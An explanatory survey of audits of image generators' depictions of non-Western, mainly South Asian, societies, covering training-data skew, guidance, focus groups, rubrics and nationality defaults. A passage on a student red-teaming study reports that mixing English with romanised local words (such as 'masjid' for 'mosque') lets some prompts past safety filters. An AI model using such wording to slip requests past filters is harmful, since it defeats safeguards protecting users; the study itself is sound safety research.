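# How image generators depict non-Western societies and what audits show

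## How image generators work and where a cultural default comes from

An image generator, or text-to-image system, is software that turns a written prompt into a picture. These systems came into wide public use in 2022, and by November 2026 people were making 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's products alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Since 2023 a growing number of researchers have audited image generators by giving them chosen prompts and measuring, counting or interpreting the resulting pictures. Many of these audits concern people and places outside the West.

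The prompt "a house of worship" names no religion, country or particular building, but the picture has to show a specific one. It will have a steeple, a dome or a temple tower, walls of stone or corrugated iron, and perhaps worshippers in some kind of dress. The image generator fills in whatever the user left out. If it keeps depicting the same culture when the prompt names none, that culture is its cultural default. A prompt that mentions no place or people, like this one, is an unmarked prompt. "A house of worship in India" is a country-named prompt, and it has a default within the country, because some religion, region or class ends up representing India.

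Image generators usually depict a place of worship as a church. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, Porikli and Porikli (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022, religion prompts such as "a place of worship", and about 83% of the pictures were Christian. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) had already reported a similar pattern in *GLIDE*, an early OpenAI system. The prompt "a religious place" tended to produce church-like buildings in a version trained on pictures without people.

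### From prompt to picture

In many commercial systems, a language model rewrites the user's prompt before the image is generated, a step known as prompt revision. Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for an image of Vienna. In one session, the language model expanded the request into a paragraph describing St Stephen's Cathedral, the State Opera, baroque buildings and busy streets full of trams, then passed it to an image model. The picture showed the cathedral and the opera house from a viewpoint that does not exist in the city. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found that revision added stereotypes of its own. They also note that users typically cannot turn it off and, on the web versions, cannot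 read the revised prompt.

The next step is text encoding. Stable Diffusion, as described in *Interpretations, Representations, and Stereotypes of Caste within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, 2024), splits the prompt into small units called tokens, and CLIP, a model trained on pairs of pictures and captions, converts them into lists of numbers. Those numbers reflect what the words appeared with in the training captions. If "worship" mostly appeared with churches, the encoding leans toward churches before the software starts generating the image.

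Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy image and the encoded prompt and estimates which part is noise. The program subtracts some of that estimate and repeats, 50 times by default on the web interface Ghosh describes, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. Developers trained the network by adding noise to real captioned pictures and having it predict the noise they had added. Since every run begins from different noise, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so identifying a default requires measuring how often something appears across many pictures.

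Many developers also tune the model on human preferences before release. People compare pictures, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the generator towards pictures that score well, so the raters' taste can also change a default. Filters affect what an audit can examine, because a refused request produces no picture. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers that check the request before generation and the picture afterwards. Urman and colleagues found that two OpenAI systems disproportionately refused political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian settings.

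Some of the most heavily used products do not fully fit this description. OpenAI (2025) states that image generation in GPT-4o is autoregressive, unlike its diffusion-based DALL·E. An autoregressive model builds a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it, much as a language model builds a sentence. GPT-4o may still use diffusion as a final step. One of OpenAI's demonstration pictures shows a whiteboard on which a diffusion stage follows the transformer, and the newsletter Interconnects offers the same arrangement as a guess, but neither establishes how the system works. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the company's image models as "built on Gemini", its language model family, which does not specify how they generate pixels. Auditors can see the inputs and outputs of such systems but have to infer what happens in between.

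### Where the default comes from

The most likely source of a cultural default is the training data. Developers train image generators on enormous collections of captioned pictures from the web. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) worked out which countries those pictures show. They took captions for 20 ordinary things, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, from three widely used datasets, used a language model to identify any place mentioned, and discarded pictures that did not contain the thing. Among English captions that named a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. A country's share closely tracked the size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.82.

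This evidence has a gap because 55.1% of captions in the largest of the three datasets, and 83.0% of those for kitchens, named no place. Pictures captioned just "kitchen" presumably do most to teach a model what a kitchen looks like when the prompt names no place, but nobody knows where these pictures come from. They probably skew Western too, since the captions that name a place do, but that skew hasn't been measured.

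Who took the photographs matters as well as how many there are. Basu and colleagues summarise *Flickr Africa* (2023), by Keziah Naggita, Julienne LaChance and Alice Xiang, as finding that web pictures of African countries often reflect Western perspectives rather than local ones. Having more pictures of a country also doesn't guarantee more variety. In the data that Basu and colleagues analysed, Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its pictures show mountains, scenic views and bridges, while the Mexican ones cover many more subjects.

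A second source of the skew is the language of the captions. When Basu and colleagues switched from English to Spanish captions, South America's share rose from 1.8% to 26.4%, and in Japanese captions Japan came first. So a good part of the skew comes from the decision to train on English text, and the web as a whole is less skewed than the English part of it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found the same tilt towards English-speaking countries in another large dataset. A dataset can also include many pictures from a country but few of its people. China was the country that captions mentioned most, but only 23% of those pictures showed a person, and the United States led among pictures with people. The method matched country names in the text, so some of the pictures counted for China may show crockery instead.

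The third source lies in how the model draws its samples. Left to itself, a diffusion model would roughly reproduce the mix in its training data, and the results would often look poor. Most systems therefore apply classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) set out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, developers blank out some of the captions, 20% of them in the case of GLIDE, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each denoising step the program then combines the two predictions:

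guided prediction = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

"Conditional" is the noise prediction given the prompt, and "unconditional" is the prediction given an empty one. With w = 0 the program ignores the prompt. With w = 1 it uses the ordinary conditional prediction. Above 1 it overshoots, pushing the picture further in whatever direction the prompt was already taking it. (Ho and Salimans write the formula so that their w is one less than this one.)

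The overshoot reduces variety because it favours pictures that match the prompt unmistakably. Guidance takes the probability that someone shown only the picture would guess the prompt, raises it to the power w − 1, and multiplies the picture's chance of appearing by the result. As an invented example, suppose 60% of the training pictures for "a house of worship" are steepled churches and 40% are plain prayer halls, and a viewer would guess the prompt with probability 0.9 for a church and 0.3 for a hall. At w = 1, the output keeps the 60:40 split. At w = 3, churches become nine times as likely relative to halls and make up 93% of the output. At w = 7.5, only about one picture in 1,900 shows a hall. Real samplers only approximate this arithmetic, but they shift the output in the same direction.

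Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off between the quality of individual pictures and the variety of the set. On small ImageNet pictures, raising w, the strength of guidance, from 1.1 to 5 lifted a score for how confidently a classifier can label each picture from 66 to 260, while the distance between the generated pictures as a set and real ones grew from 1.55 to 26.22. They warned that the loss of variety could do harm where some parts of the data are already underrepresented. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same fall in variety for Stable Diffusion 1.4 as w rises from 3.5 to 7.5. Nichol and colleagues generated "a religious place" twice from identical starting noise and found that guidance strengthened the tilt towards churches. Developers accept the loss of variety because people like the results. The human judges in the GLIDE study clearly preferred guided pictures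 for realism.

The formula also suggests that guidance would push images for country-named prompts toward stereotypes, even if the training data were perfectly balanced. This is an inference. None of these experiments tested it. An ordinary concrete apartment block in Pune could be in many countries, so a viewer shown a picture of it would seldom guess that the prompt was "a house in India". Guidance should therefore make such buildings less common in the output and favour features that distinguish India from other countries.

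### Four faults that audits often mix

People who call a picture "biased" may be making any of at least four different complaints. The simplest is that it shows the wrong object, as when someone asks for the Badshahi Mosque in Lahore and gets another mosque. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) found that South Asian participants demanded this kind of accuracy only for subjects with a recognised appearance, and did not expect one correct picture of "a South Asian family".

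A wrong default is a fault in what a generator produces when the prompt names no culture, such as churches for "a house of worship". Too little variety is a fault in a whole set of pictures, and it can occur even when each picture is accurate. Auditors sometimes measure variety with the Hill number, borrowed from ecology, which gives the effective number of kinds in a set. In a version that gives more weight to common kinds, 90 churches and 10 mosques count as about 1.2 kinds of building rather than two. Demeaning content shows a place or people as poor, dirty or backward when the prompt didn't ask for that.

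Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place, as a test by Basu and colleagues shows. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.3 for 250 pictures of each thing in each country, with prompts such as "photo of a car in India". Naming the country deals with the wrong default, and the pictures did include some local cues. But the Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while real photographs of Indian cars showed a wide variety. The generated pictures also covered almost none of the range in the real ones, though they looked fairly realistic. This lack of variety appeared on every continent, whereas dilapidated cars were much less of a problem for the United States. A single bias score would not have separated the two problems. However, the judgement about the cars came from looking at examples, and the prompts were less detailed than real captions, which may explain part of the gap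 in variety.

### What each kind of audit can establish

The main audit designs suit different questions, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between audits. Qadri and colleagues ran focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. Porikli and Porikli had people label pictures by race, gender, age and other traits, then counted the labels. Ghosh compared sets of 100 pictures using CLIP similarity, a score of how alike two images are, then checked the results by eye. Urman and colleagues studied the rewritten prompts themselves, from 8,960 originals in 15 languages. In a fifth design, people from a region rate pictures of it. Melissa Hall and colleagues used this design in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (2024) and found that ideas of what represents a place differ from region to region.

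| Design | Example | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus group | Qadri and colleagues | What knowledgeable viewers find wrong, and why it matters to them | How often the fault occurs, since each prompt had only four pictures |
| Counted attributes | Porikli and Porikli | Rates, and differences between models | Anything the labels leave out, or whether viewers object |
| Image similarity | Ghosh | Which group's pictures lie closest to the default | What the likeness consists of, unless someone looks |
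| Ratings by local people | Hall and colleagues | Whether people from a place accept the pictures | One verdict for everyone, since raters disagree |
| Text analysis of revised prompts | Urman and colleagues | Whether a stereotype enters before the drawing starts | What the final picture shows, or what a fair one would be |

The labels used in an audit can determine its result. Porikli and Porikli sorted people into White, Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern and Other, categories they align with US Census definitions. South Asians, about a quarter of humanity, have no category of their own and are counted as "Other". Focus groups avoid this problem but have other limitations. Qadri and colleagues required English and recruited largely through academic and cultural institutions, and they acknowledge that their participants may mostly reflect the urban upper classes. The researchers also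 chose which images the groups saw.

### "Non-Western" and "country" as stand-ins for culture

Most audits use "non-Western" loosely, for places outside Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The term groups together Lagos, Lahore and Osaka, which have little else in common. It is also an unreliable guide to where stereotyping occurs. When Urman and colleagues measured how far prompt revision reduced each setting to a few stock words, Swiss and Nordic settings were reduced the most, with snow and chalets added to prompts on almost any subject.

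Countries are easier to test than cultures because a country's name fits in a prompt, but a country is only a rough stand-in for a culture. Urman and colleagues write "context" instead of "country", partly because their list includes Palestine and Taiwan, and they test Switzerland separately in three languages. Qadri and colleagues worked with three countries but counted ten linguistic and fourteen regional groups among their 36 participants. The prompt "Indian person" covers people of every caste, but Ghosh found that Stable Diffusion's images for it most resembled its images of the higher castes.

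## What South Asian participants saw: focus groups, rubrics and local testing

Before 2023, researchers who tested image generators for bias mostly decided for themselves what to measure. Qadri and colleagues at Google Research left much of that decision to their focus group participants. The team describes its work as the first empirical study of image generators in South Asia, and later research on the region builds on it.

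The researchers' call for participants drew 219 replies. They turned away people who had only visited as tourists or who worked for a major technology firm, and invited 52 others. The final group had 36 participants: 15 for Pakistan, 13 for India and 8 for Bangladesh. Seventeen were academics, nine worked in museums, the arts and similar fields, and the other ten knew the culture mainly from living in it.

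Each participant attended two 90-minute focus groups, three weeks apart, with others from the same country. In the first, they discussed good and bad portrayals of their culture in the media and looked at sample pictures. They then filled in a survey proposing prompts, landmarks, festivals, artists and stories that a generator should be able to handle. The researchers tried out the suggestions, merged some, and reworded any that were likely to fail for reasons unrelated to culture. For instance, "a day in Lahore" might produce a picture of daylight, so they changed it to ask for people spending their day in Lahore.

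That left 120 prompts. The researchers sent each one to two generators chosen at random from four (the published examples come from DALL·E, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and Parti) and kept the first two pictures from each. Keeping the first two gave them little room to select the most striking failures, although they had already seen some results when they settled on the prompts. In the second session, every participant judged the pictures for four or five prompts.

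### Subjects the generators missed

Some pictures did not show what the prompt asked for. Heer Ranjha is a famous love story about a couple from rural Punjab, and Ranjha comes from a farming family. DALL·E produced a man on his own in fine clothes, whom one Pakistani participant described as a stereotypical north Indian monarch. Heer did not appear in any of the pictures. Parti depicted Baitul Mukarram, the national mosque of Bangladesh, as a generic mosque with a green dome, which the real building does not have. Prompts about the Mughal empire produced buildings that looked Ottoman, Gulf Arab or even East Asian.

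The generators also could not imitate the painters Sadequain and Gulgee from Pakistan, Tagore from India or Zainul Abedin from Bangladesh. Participants found this especially frustrating because the sample pictures in the first session had included easily recognisable imitations of Monet and Picasso. Their complaint is convincing because those imitations rule out a general inability to copy a painter's style.

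Image generators' recognition of landmarks and festivals also varied within South Asia. Participants thought the generators depicted the Qutub Minar and the Red Fort, both in Delhi, better than landmarks in Pakistan or Bangladesh. The generators failed to depict Rajwadi Holi, a regional form of the spring festival.

### India for South Asia, and one India for the rest

When generators left out a culture, they usually replaced it with a more dominant one. Western culture was the most familiar substitute. The prompt "Toddler in marketplace" produced white toddlers in Western grocery stores, and "Children eating fried street food in Varanasi" produced several light-skinned children despite naming an Indian city.

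Participants from Pakistan and Bangladesh were more interested in how the images seemed to represent the whole region as India. They described the clothes in pictures of a "South Asian family" as Indian, and the Bangladeshis noticed that saris had Indian patterns and styling. Prompts using "Deshi", a word for Bangladeshi people, produced figures who looked Rajasthani.

An Indian default could be defended for "South Asia", since most South Asians live in India, but not for prompts that named Bangladesh. Pictures for Bangladeshi Language Day contained Hindi text, although the day honours protesters killed in 1952 while demanding official status for Bengali. Pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans, whom one participant took for Indian soldiers.

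Images of India had their own default, which Qadri and colleagues describe as upper-caste and north Indian. The prompt "Indian food" returned only dishes that participants associated with the north. "Indian houses of worship" were mostly Hindu, despite the country's large Muslim and Christian minorities. A Dalit academic (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) noted that images of "Indian cultural dancers" prominently featured Bharatanatyam, an upper-caste form, and left out folk dances from marginalised castes. But Bharatanatyam comes from Tamil Nadu, in the far south, so caste and region are better treated as separate defaults that often coincide. Ghosh later measured the caste default on its own.

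Groups noticed different problems depending on who was in them. The Indian focus groups put much less emphasis than other groups on how Indian the "South Asian" pictures looked. Only participants from an oppressed caste described the stereotypes of Dalits in depth. An audit that recruited only well-off Indians could therefore have found far fewer problems with the same pictures.

### Stereotypes and the outsider's gaze

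Other pictures showed the right subject, but only through a few stock features. Qadri and colleagues call these stereotypes cultural tropes. The prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar" produced dusty streets with a few rickshaws. A Pakistani participant had hoped for the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork. Pictures of shopping in Pakistani cities showed old open-air markets, never modern upscale ones. "Daily life of a Dalit person" produced images of dirt and hardship, with none of the songs, dances or festivals that the Dalit academic considered just as much a part of daily life.

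The images showed Muslim life mainly as worship. In pictures of a "Political protest in Pakistan", every man wore a shalwar kameez (a long shirt over loose trousers) and most wore prayer caps, although Western clothes are common among Pakistani men. In "A Family Celebrating Eid", all the women and girls had their heads covered. Participants didn't mind headscarves at a religious festival but objected to seeing them every time. Four pictures per prompt are weak evidence of a pattern, so the complaint rests more on repetition across different prompts.

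The study uses the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's idea of a "regime of representation" to explain what connects these failures. The term means the dominant system of images and stories through which the media depict a group, usually one with little say in how it is shown. A picture of a dusty street in Peshawar may be accurate, but it does harm when films, news photographs and postcards nearly all show the same street, because viewers then take it for the whole city. For South Asia, the best-known regime is Orientalism, the name Edward Said gave in 1978 to a Western tradition of describing the East as backward, passive and strange.

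The "outsider's gaze" is the point of view built into such images. Visitors photograph what differs from home, and one Indian participant said the generated pictures felt like a tourist's photos. Another compared them to early colonial photography, in which lighting and film suited white skin and left dark bodies indistinct. The outsider can also be South Asian, as when an upper-caste person depicts Dalit life or an Indian depicts Bangladesh. This is the most useful part of the theory because it explains substitutions within the region that "Western bias" cannot.

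The researchers found a pattern but could not say why a given image came out as it did, because they did not vary the words of a prompt one at a time. They also state that they are not judging any particular model, and all four generators date from 2022 or earlier. The participants probably included few poorer or rural South Asians, who might have objected to other things.

The participants also disagreed about whether better pictures would help. One from India worried that if anyone could generate a print in the style of kalamkari, a traditional textile art, mass production would push the artisans further into obscurity. More accurate imitations would make that problem worse. A participant from Pakistan wondered whether it was better to opt out, because existing media were so lopsided that no generator trained on them could be fair.

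### Turning judgements into a checklist

It is impractical to reconvene 36 people every time a company releases a new model. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reuse participants' knowledge without calling them back. The researchers asked people what a good picture of an object must contain and turned the answers into a rubric, a list of yes-or-no conditions that someone else can apply to any new picture.

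The Indian part of the study involved nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. (A parallel part covered blind and low-vision people in Britain.) The Tamil groups discussed the pallanguzhi, a board game played with shells or seeds in rows of pits, and the mridangam, a double-headed drum. The Kerala groups discussed the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, or snake boat, a long racing boat with a raised end. Each group of four or five looked at 16 generated pictures, considered whether each suited a tourism advertisement, and then discussed their reasons.

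Many of the participants' reasons concerned how the objects are used. The mridangam must have a black disc on each drumhead because the disc gives the drum its tone, and leather straps along the body because players tune it with them. The snake boat's rubric has ten conditions, including that the boat be narrow with a pointed stern and that, if a crew is visible, the rowers sit in pairs with one person standing to direct them. When the researchers had GPT-4o write rubrics for the same objects, it left out the drum's black disc and allowed the saree to be silk, whereas participants insisted on cotton.

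The test is strict because a picture passes only if it meets every condition. If a generator met each of the snake boat's ten conditions 90% of the time, independently, only about 35% of its pictures would pass. The researchers also dropped any condition on which participants strongly disagreed. They acknowledge that this can favour the dominant view within a community, a risk Qadri and colleagues had warned about.

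The objects' names caused problems before scoring began. They are Tamil and Malayalam words with no direct English translation, and image generators handle those scripts poorly, so the researchers spelled them in Roman letters. Given "a photo of a Chundan Vallam", Stable Diffusion 3 produced South Asian homes, people and food, but no boat. The name apparently affected only which region the images showed. DALL·E 3 did better because its built-in prompt revision replaced the name with a detailed English description. The researchers therefore copied DALL·E's descriptions into the prompts for the Stable Diffusion and Flux models.

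This made the pictures relevant, but it also made the models harder to compare. The sample description for the saree describes one neatly folded on a table, while the rubric requires the pleats and drape to be visible. The snake boat description mentions intricate carvings, but the rubric requires a plain bow. Some of the low scores for Stable Diffusion and Flux may therefore reflect the borrowed prompts, whereas OpenAI's two models received only the short prompt.

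A researcher who had run the workshops then scored ten new pictures of each object from each of five models. The table gives Johnson and colleagues' results for three of the models. The other two, Flux.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, produced no pictures of Indian objects that passed. The last column shows how many of all 50 pictures passed when GPT-4o applied the same rubric.

| Object | GPT Image-1 | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | All five models, human scorer | All five models, GPT-4o as scorer |
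|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallanguzhi | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 18% | 12% |
| Mridangam | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10% | 21% |
| Kasavu saree | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 12% | 21% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 17% |

The rubric also shows what kind of mistake each model makes. GPT Image-1's failed drums mostly had the right parts, but their bodies had decorative patterns that didn't belong there. Every drum from DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion lacked the black disc. A single pass rate would count a nearly correct drum and a different instrument as the same failure.

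Automating the scoring did not work well. GPT-4o agreed with the human scorer on 78% to 88% of the pictures of the four Indian objects, but nearly all the pictures were failures, so rejecting every picture would have matched the human scorer at least as often for each object, and every time for the snake boat. GPT-4o was particularly unreliable on shape, matching the human judgement of the boat's stern only 43% of the time.

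The rubrics may also fail to capture some of what participants thought. They matched the majority view on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but the researchers had derived the rubrics from those same pictures. A rubric also gives only one answer per picture, while participants disagreed among themselves about 10 of the 16 pallanguzhi pictures.

Raters also apply a rubric to one picture at a time. They can use it to check whether a drum is a mridangam, but not whether many pictures of South Asian families lack variety.

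### Small groups rating their own country

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, also intended to build a standard test. They reviewed 27 earlier studies and collected the things researchers had used to represent culture, such as food, clothing and festivals. Then they held three online workshops with 34 people from a wide range of countries. The participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned them against a universal test, and the researchers gave up the plan. One difficulty was that people often sensed something wrong with a picture but could not say what, a reaction that a yes-or-no condition cannot capture. One participant called the images "kind of off".

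The researchers settled on a procedure in which evaluators first write down who they are and what they expect to see, then generate the pictures, rate them and discuss them as a group. They tried it on eight countries, of which Pakistan was the only South Asian one. They used 13 prompts per country and three pictures per prompt, for a total of 312 pictures. For each country, a member of the research team and two or three other people from the same culture rated the pictures. The published examples come from Google's Gemini.

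The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures, and they found about half of those demeaning as well. The Pakistani group said the shalwar kameez looked like a theatrical costume rather than everyday clothing. They also saw no contemporary architecture. Pakistanis in the 2023 focus groups had made similar remarks about a different set of models.

The Pakistani evaluators agreed with one another more than any other group did, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kiden and colleagues suspect that this is because the evaluators were similar, as all were women in the same age range. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, objected to a picture in which two men found nothing demeaning.

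The Swiss evaluators found a stereotype in every picture but called none of them demeaning. The Ugandan evaluators called 60% of theirs demeaning, often because the pictures showed only poor and rural scenes, even for the capital, Kampala. The Swiss explained that their stereotypes matched an idealised image that Switzerland itself promotes to tourists. This fits Hall's idea of a regime of representation rather well, because a stereotype seems to hurt less when the people it depicts helped create it. It also means that counting stereotypes is a poor way to measure harm. The percentages are only rough, though, because each country had just three or four raters.

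### Students in Punjab and Karnataka look for failures

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, also worked with local testers, but on a far larger scale. They used red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. They partnered with universities in Phagwara in Punjab, Mangalore in Karnataka, Kano in Nigeria and Cape Coast in Ghana. In India they deliberately avoided the big metropolitan centres and chose one northern and one southern city.

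Students first attended workshops on the harms that image generators can cause. Over about 12 weeks, they wrote their own prompts, preferably harmless-looking ones, and each prompt returned 12 pictures from a pool of seven models whose names were hidden. Students submitted any picture they found harmful, with an explanation. The collection holds 26,139 pairs of prompt and picture, from about 20,500 different prompts. At least 260 students in Karnataka and Punjab took part, submitting 7,536 and 6,886 of the pairs respectively. The work was sometimes unpleasant, and the project paid for a counsellor in Punjab, whom roughly 39% of the students there consulted.

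The submission form offered four kinds of harm: sexual content, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. If none fitted, students could describe the problem in their own words, and the most informative examples come from these comments. In Karnataka, testers reported that "Onam", the harvest festival of neighbouring Kerala, produced images of people mourning a death. Signboards in Kannada or Tulu, two languages of the state, were unreadable. Performers of Yakshagana, a local form of dance theatre with its own elaborate costumes and make-up, appeared as generic classical dancers.

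Testers in Punjab found that image generators depicted the Chera dynasty of southern India as East Asian people. The goddess Saraswati held a guitar instead of her veena, a traditional string instrument. Vada pav, a potato snack from Mumbai, appeared as burgers and chips. Pictures for Diwali, the festival of lights, showed Holi, the festival of colours.

Students in Punjab tested images of a southern dynasty, and students in Karnataka tested images of another state's festival, so not all of this is local knowledge in the strict sense. Some of the students may have come from those places, since universities draw students from all over India. It is risky to read the Punjab results as a Punjabi view of Punjab.

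Several comments closely match the 2023 complaints. "Bride in Indian marriage" produced only north Indian ceremonies, and "Gods worshipped in India" produced only Hindu gods. Streets, homes and workplaces looked poor and dirty, sometimes even when the prompt suggested otherwise, as with one about a boy in Jharkhand going to high school to study physics. "South Indian street vendor" produced almost only dark-skinned people.

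Other submissions are harder to classify because the generator had done what the prompt asked. One student in Karnataka objected to a monitor lizard inside an Indian house, which is a bad omen. Others objected to people wearing sandals in a temple, or to a Sikh man smoking at the Golden Temple. Rastogi and colleagues call this "normative dissonance", a mismatch between the categories in safety guidelines and a community's moral boundaries, and they leave open what a developer should do. These cases should be counted separately from errors like the guitar in Saraswati's hands. Monitor lizards do get into houses, and a generator that could not show this would leave out part of Indian life to avoid upsetting some viewers.

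Romanised local words also caused problems for the text filters that screen prompts. Many students mixed English with another language, so the researchers compared the mixed prompts with full English translations. One filter passed a prompt about serving raw pork in a "masjid" but flagged the same sentence with "mosque". A filter called ShieldGemma flagged only the translation for 2.13% of the mixed prompts and only the original for 1.57%. For a second filter, Perspective API, the figures were 5.27% and 4.97%. The researchers emphasise that mixed language can get past a filter, but their figures suggest that it makes filters erratic in both directions, so people who write innocent prompts in mixed language will also have some of them flagged.

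The collection cannot show how common these failures are, because students recorded only the pictures they objected to. The research team also circulated examples of good submissions and discouraged well-known or repetitive ones, which favours unusual failures over typical ones. The results may not reflect the state of the technology at publication either, since Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of the models used, came out in 2022, before the focus groups had reported. The pool also contained Stable Diffusion 2.1, two versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and Google's Imagen 2, Imagen 2.5 and MUSE 2.2.

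### Which of the 2023 failures persist

Newer work that checked for the 2023 failures found most of them again. Generators still failed to depict named subjects correctly, such as the snake boat and Saraswati's veena. They still represented India with North Indian and Hindu subjects. Everyday scenes still looked poor or out of date in the Indian submissions and, to some extent, in the pictures of Pakistan. There is weaker evidence that generators still reduce Muslim life to worship, because the Pakistani evaluators in the newer work complained more about costume than about religion.

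These studies do not firmly establish that the failures have persisted. To show that, researchers would have to give the same prompts to an old model and a new one and have similar people judge both sets of images. None of the three later studies reran the 120 prompts from 2023. The red-teaming project mostly tested models from the same period, some from the same families, so it shows that far more people object to the same things but does not show that developers have failed to fix them. The Pakistani ratings involve a later system, but they come from a handful of people using different prompts.

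The rubrics come closest to a fair comparison over time, because two of the models were OpenAI's and received the same short prompts. Across the four Indian objects, DALL·E 3, from 2023, produced 3 passing pictures out of 40, and GPT Image-1, from 2025, produced 16. That is a large improvement in depicting named objects, although none of the snake boat pictures passed. OpenAI has released newer systems since, so the 2023 focus groups are probably out of date as evidence that current generators cannot depict South Asian objects.

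No such before-and-after figure exists for the defaults. Researchers have followed up least on how generators use India to represent all of South Asia. The Pakistani evaluators judged pictures for prompts about their own country, so their ratings can't show what a generator produces for "South Asian". None of the three later studies had a group of Bangladeshis rate pictures of Bangladesh, so nobody has checked whether generators still put Hindi text in pictures of Language Day.

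## Pictures of people by nationality and at work

Focus groups cannot measure how strong a default is, so other auditors generate dozens of pictures from the same prompt and count or compare them. The simplest such prompt is "a person".

### Which nationality is closest to "a person"

Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, tested Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model from 2022. They generated 50 pictures for "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 variants, which added a gender, a place (six continents and 27 countries) or both. To compare two prompts, they averaged the CLIP similarity of all 2,500 pairs of pictures. A score near 1 means the pictures are almost the same. The researchers also compared pictures by eye and judged those scoring above 0.63 mostly very similar and those between 0.28 and 0.41 somewhat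 dissimilar.

The default person was closest to people from the United States (0.77) and Australia (0.74), and furthest from people from Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). By continent, Europe scored highest at 0.71 and Africa lowest at 0.41, although the paper's abstract gives slightly different figures and ranks Asia last. The gender default was much weaker. "A person" scored 0.64 against "a man" and 0.59 against "a woman", which only weakly supports the word "man" in the paper's title.

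CLIP has biases of its own. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion uses CLIP too, but this doesn't help much, because a measure with the same biases as the generator can fail to detect them. Their visual inspection is better evidence. They saw light-skinned faces in the default pictures and in those for the countries closest to the default, and dark-skinned faces in those for the countries furthest from it. The American pictures also varied more among themselves than the Papua New Guinean ones did. A varied set tends to score lower on similarity to any other set, so the American pictures ranked closest to the default even though their variety probably lowered their score.

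Images of "a person from Asia" most resembled images of people from Japan and least resembled those of people from Bangladesh. Images of "a person from Oceania" resembled those of Australians, with similarity scores of 0.68 to 0.77 depending on the gender in the prompt, compared with 0.23 to 0.31 for people from Papua New Guinea. The researchers saw no Indigenous people in the images of Americans.

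Ghosh and Caliskan also discovered by accident that the generator sexualised some women. Its safety filter kept blacking out pictures of women from countries such as Colombia and Venezuela, so they ran the pictures through a detector for sexually suggestive content. Venezuelan women scored 0.77 on average and British women 0.16. Ghosh and Caliskan say the pattern affects Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women, but their numbers clearly support only the Latin American and Mexican part. Indian women scored 0.39, not far above American women at 0.32, while Egyptian women scored 0.28, and Japanese and Ethiopian women scored lower than British women. The exact values also need caution, because the detector's probabilities for five categories should total 1, yet the averages for two of them add up to 1.24 for Colombia.

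### Counting turbans, sombreros and flags

*How AI reduces the world to stereotypes*, published by the news site Rest of World in October 2023, counted visible features instead of measuring similarity. Journalists asked Midjourney, a commercial image generator, for Chinese, Indian, Indonesian, Mexican, Nigerian and American versions of five subjects: a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food. They collected 100 pictures of each combination, 3,000 in all.

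Of the 100 pictures of "an Indian person", 99 seemed to show a man, nearly always over 60, and 92 showed a turban or similar headwear. Most of the men also wore prayer beads and a mark on the forehead, which made many of them resemble Hindu holy men. Ninety-nine of the 100 pictures of Mexicans showed a sombrero or a similar hat. The Nigerians wore clothes that looked traditional, but Doyin Atewologun, who runs an inclusion consultancy, could not match the clothes to any of the country's more than 300 ethnic groups. Few of the Nigerian women wore anything like a hijab, although about half of Nigerians are Muslim.

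Midjourney's pictures of Americans also lacked variety. All 100 pictures of "an American person" contained a flag, and 94 showed women. A flag also appeared on 84 of the 100 plates of American food. None of the pictures of people of other nationalities contained one. This fits the earlier inference about guidance, because a flag identifies the country and an ordinary American face does not. But Midjourney did not answer questions about its training data, so the explanation remains a guess. A flag can also appear with a person of any age or religion, whereas the pictures of Indians converged on one age and one religion.

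For four of the six countries, the median woman's skin was at least two levels lighter than that of the median "person" on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-level classification that dermatologists use. But the "person" pictures mostly showed men over 60, while the women were mostly between 18 and 40, so this comparison can't separate the effect of sex from that of age. The word "Indian" also caused confusion, and at least two of the people pictured wore Native American headdresses. Ghosh and Caliskan's wording, "a person from India", would probably have avoided this.

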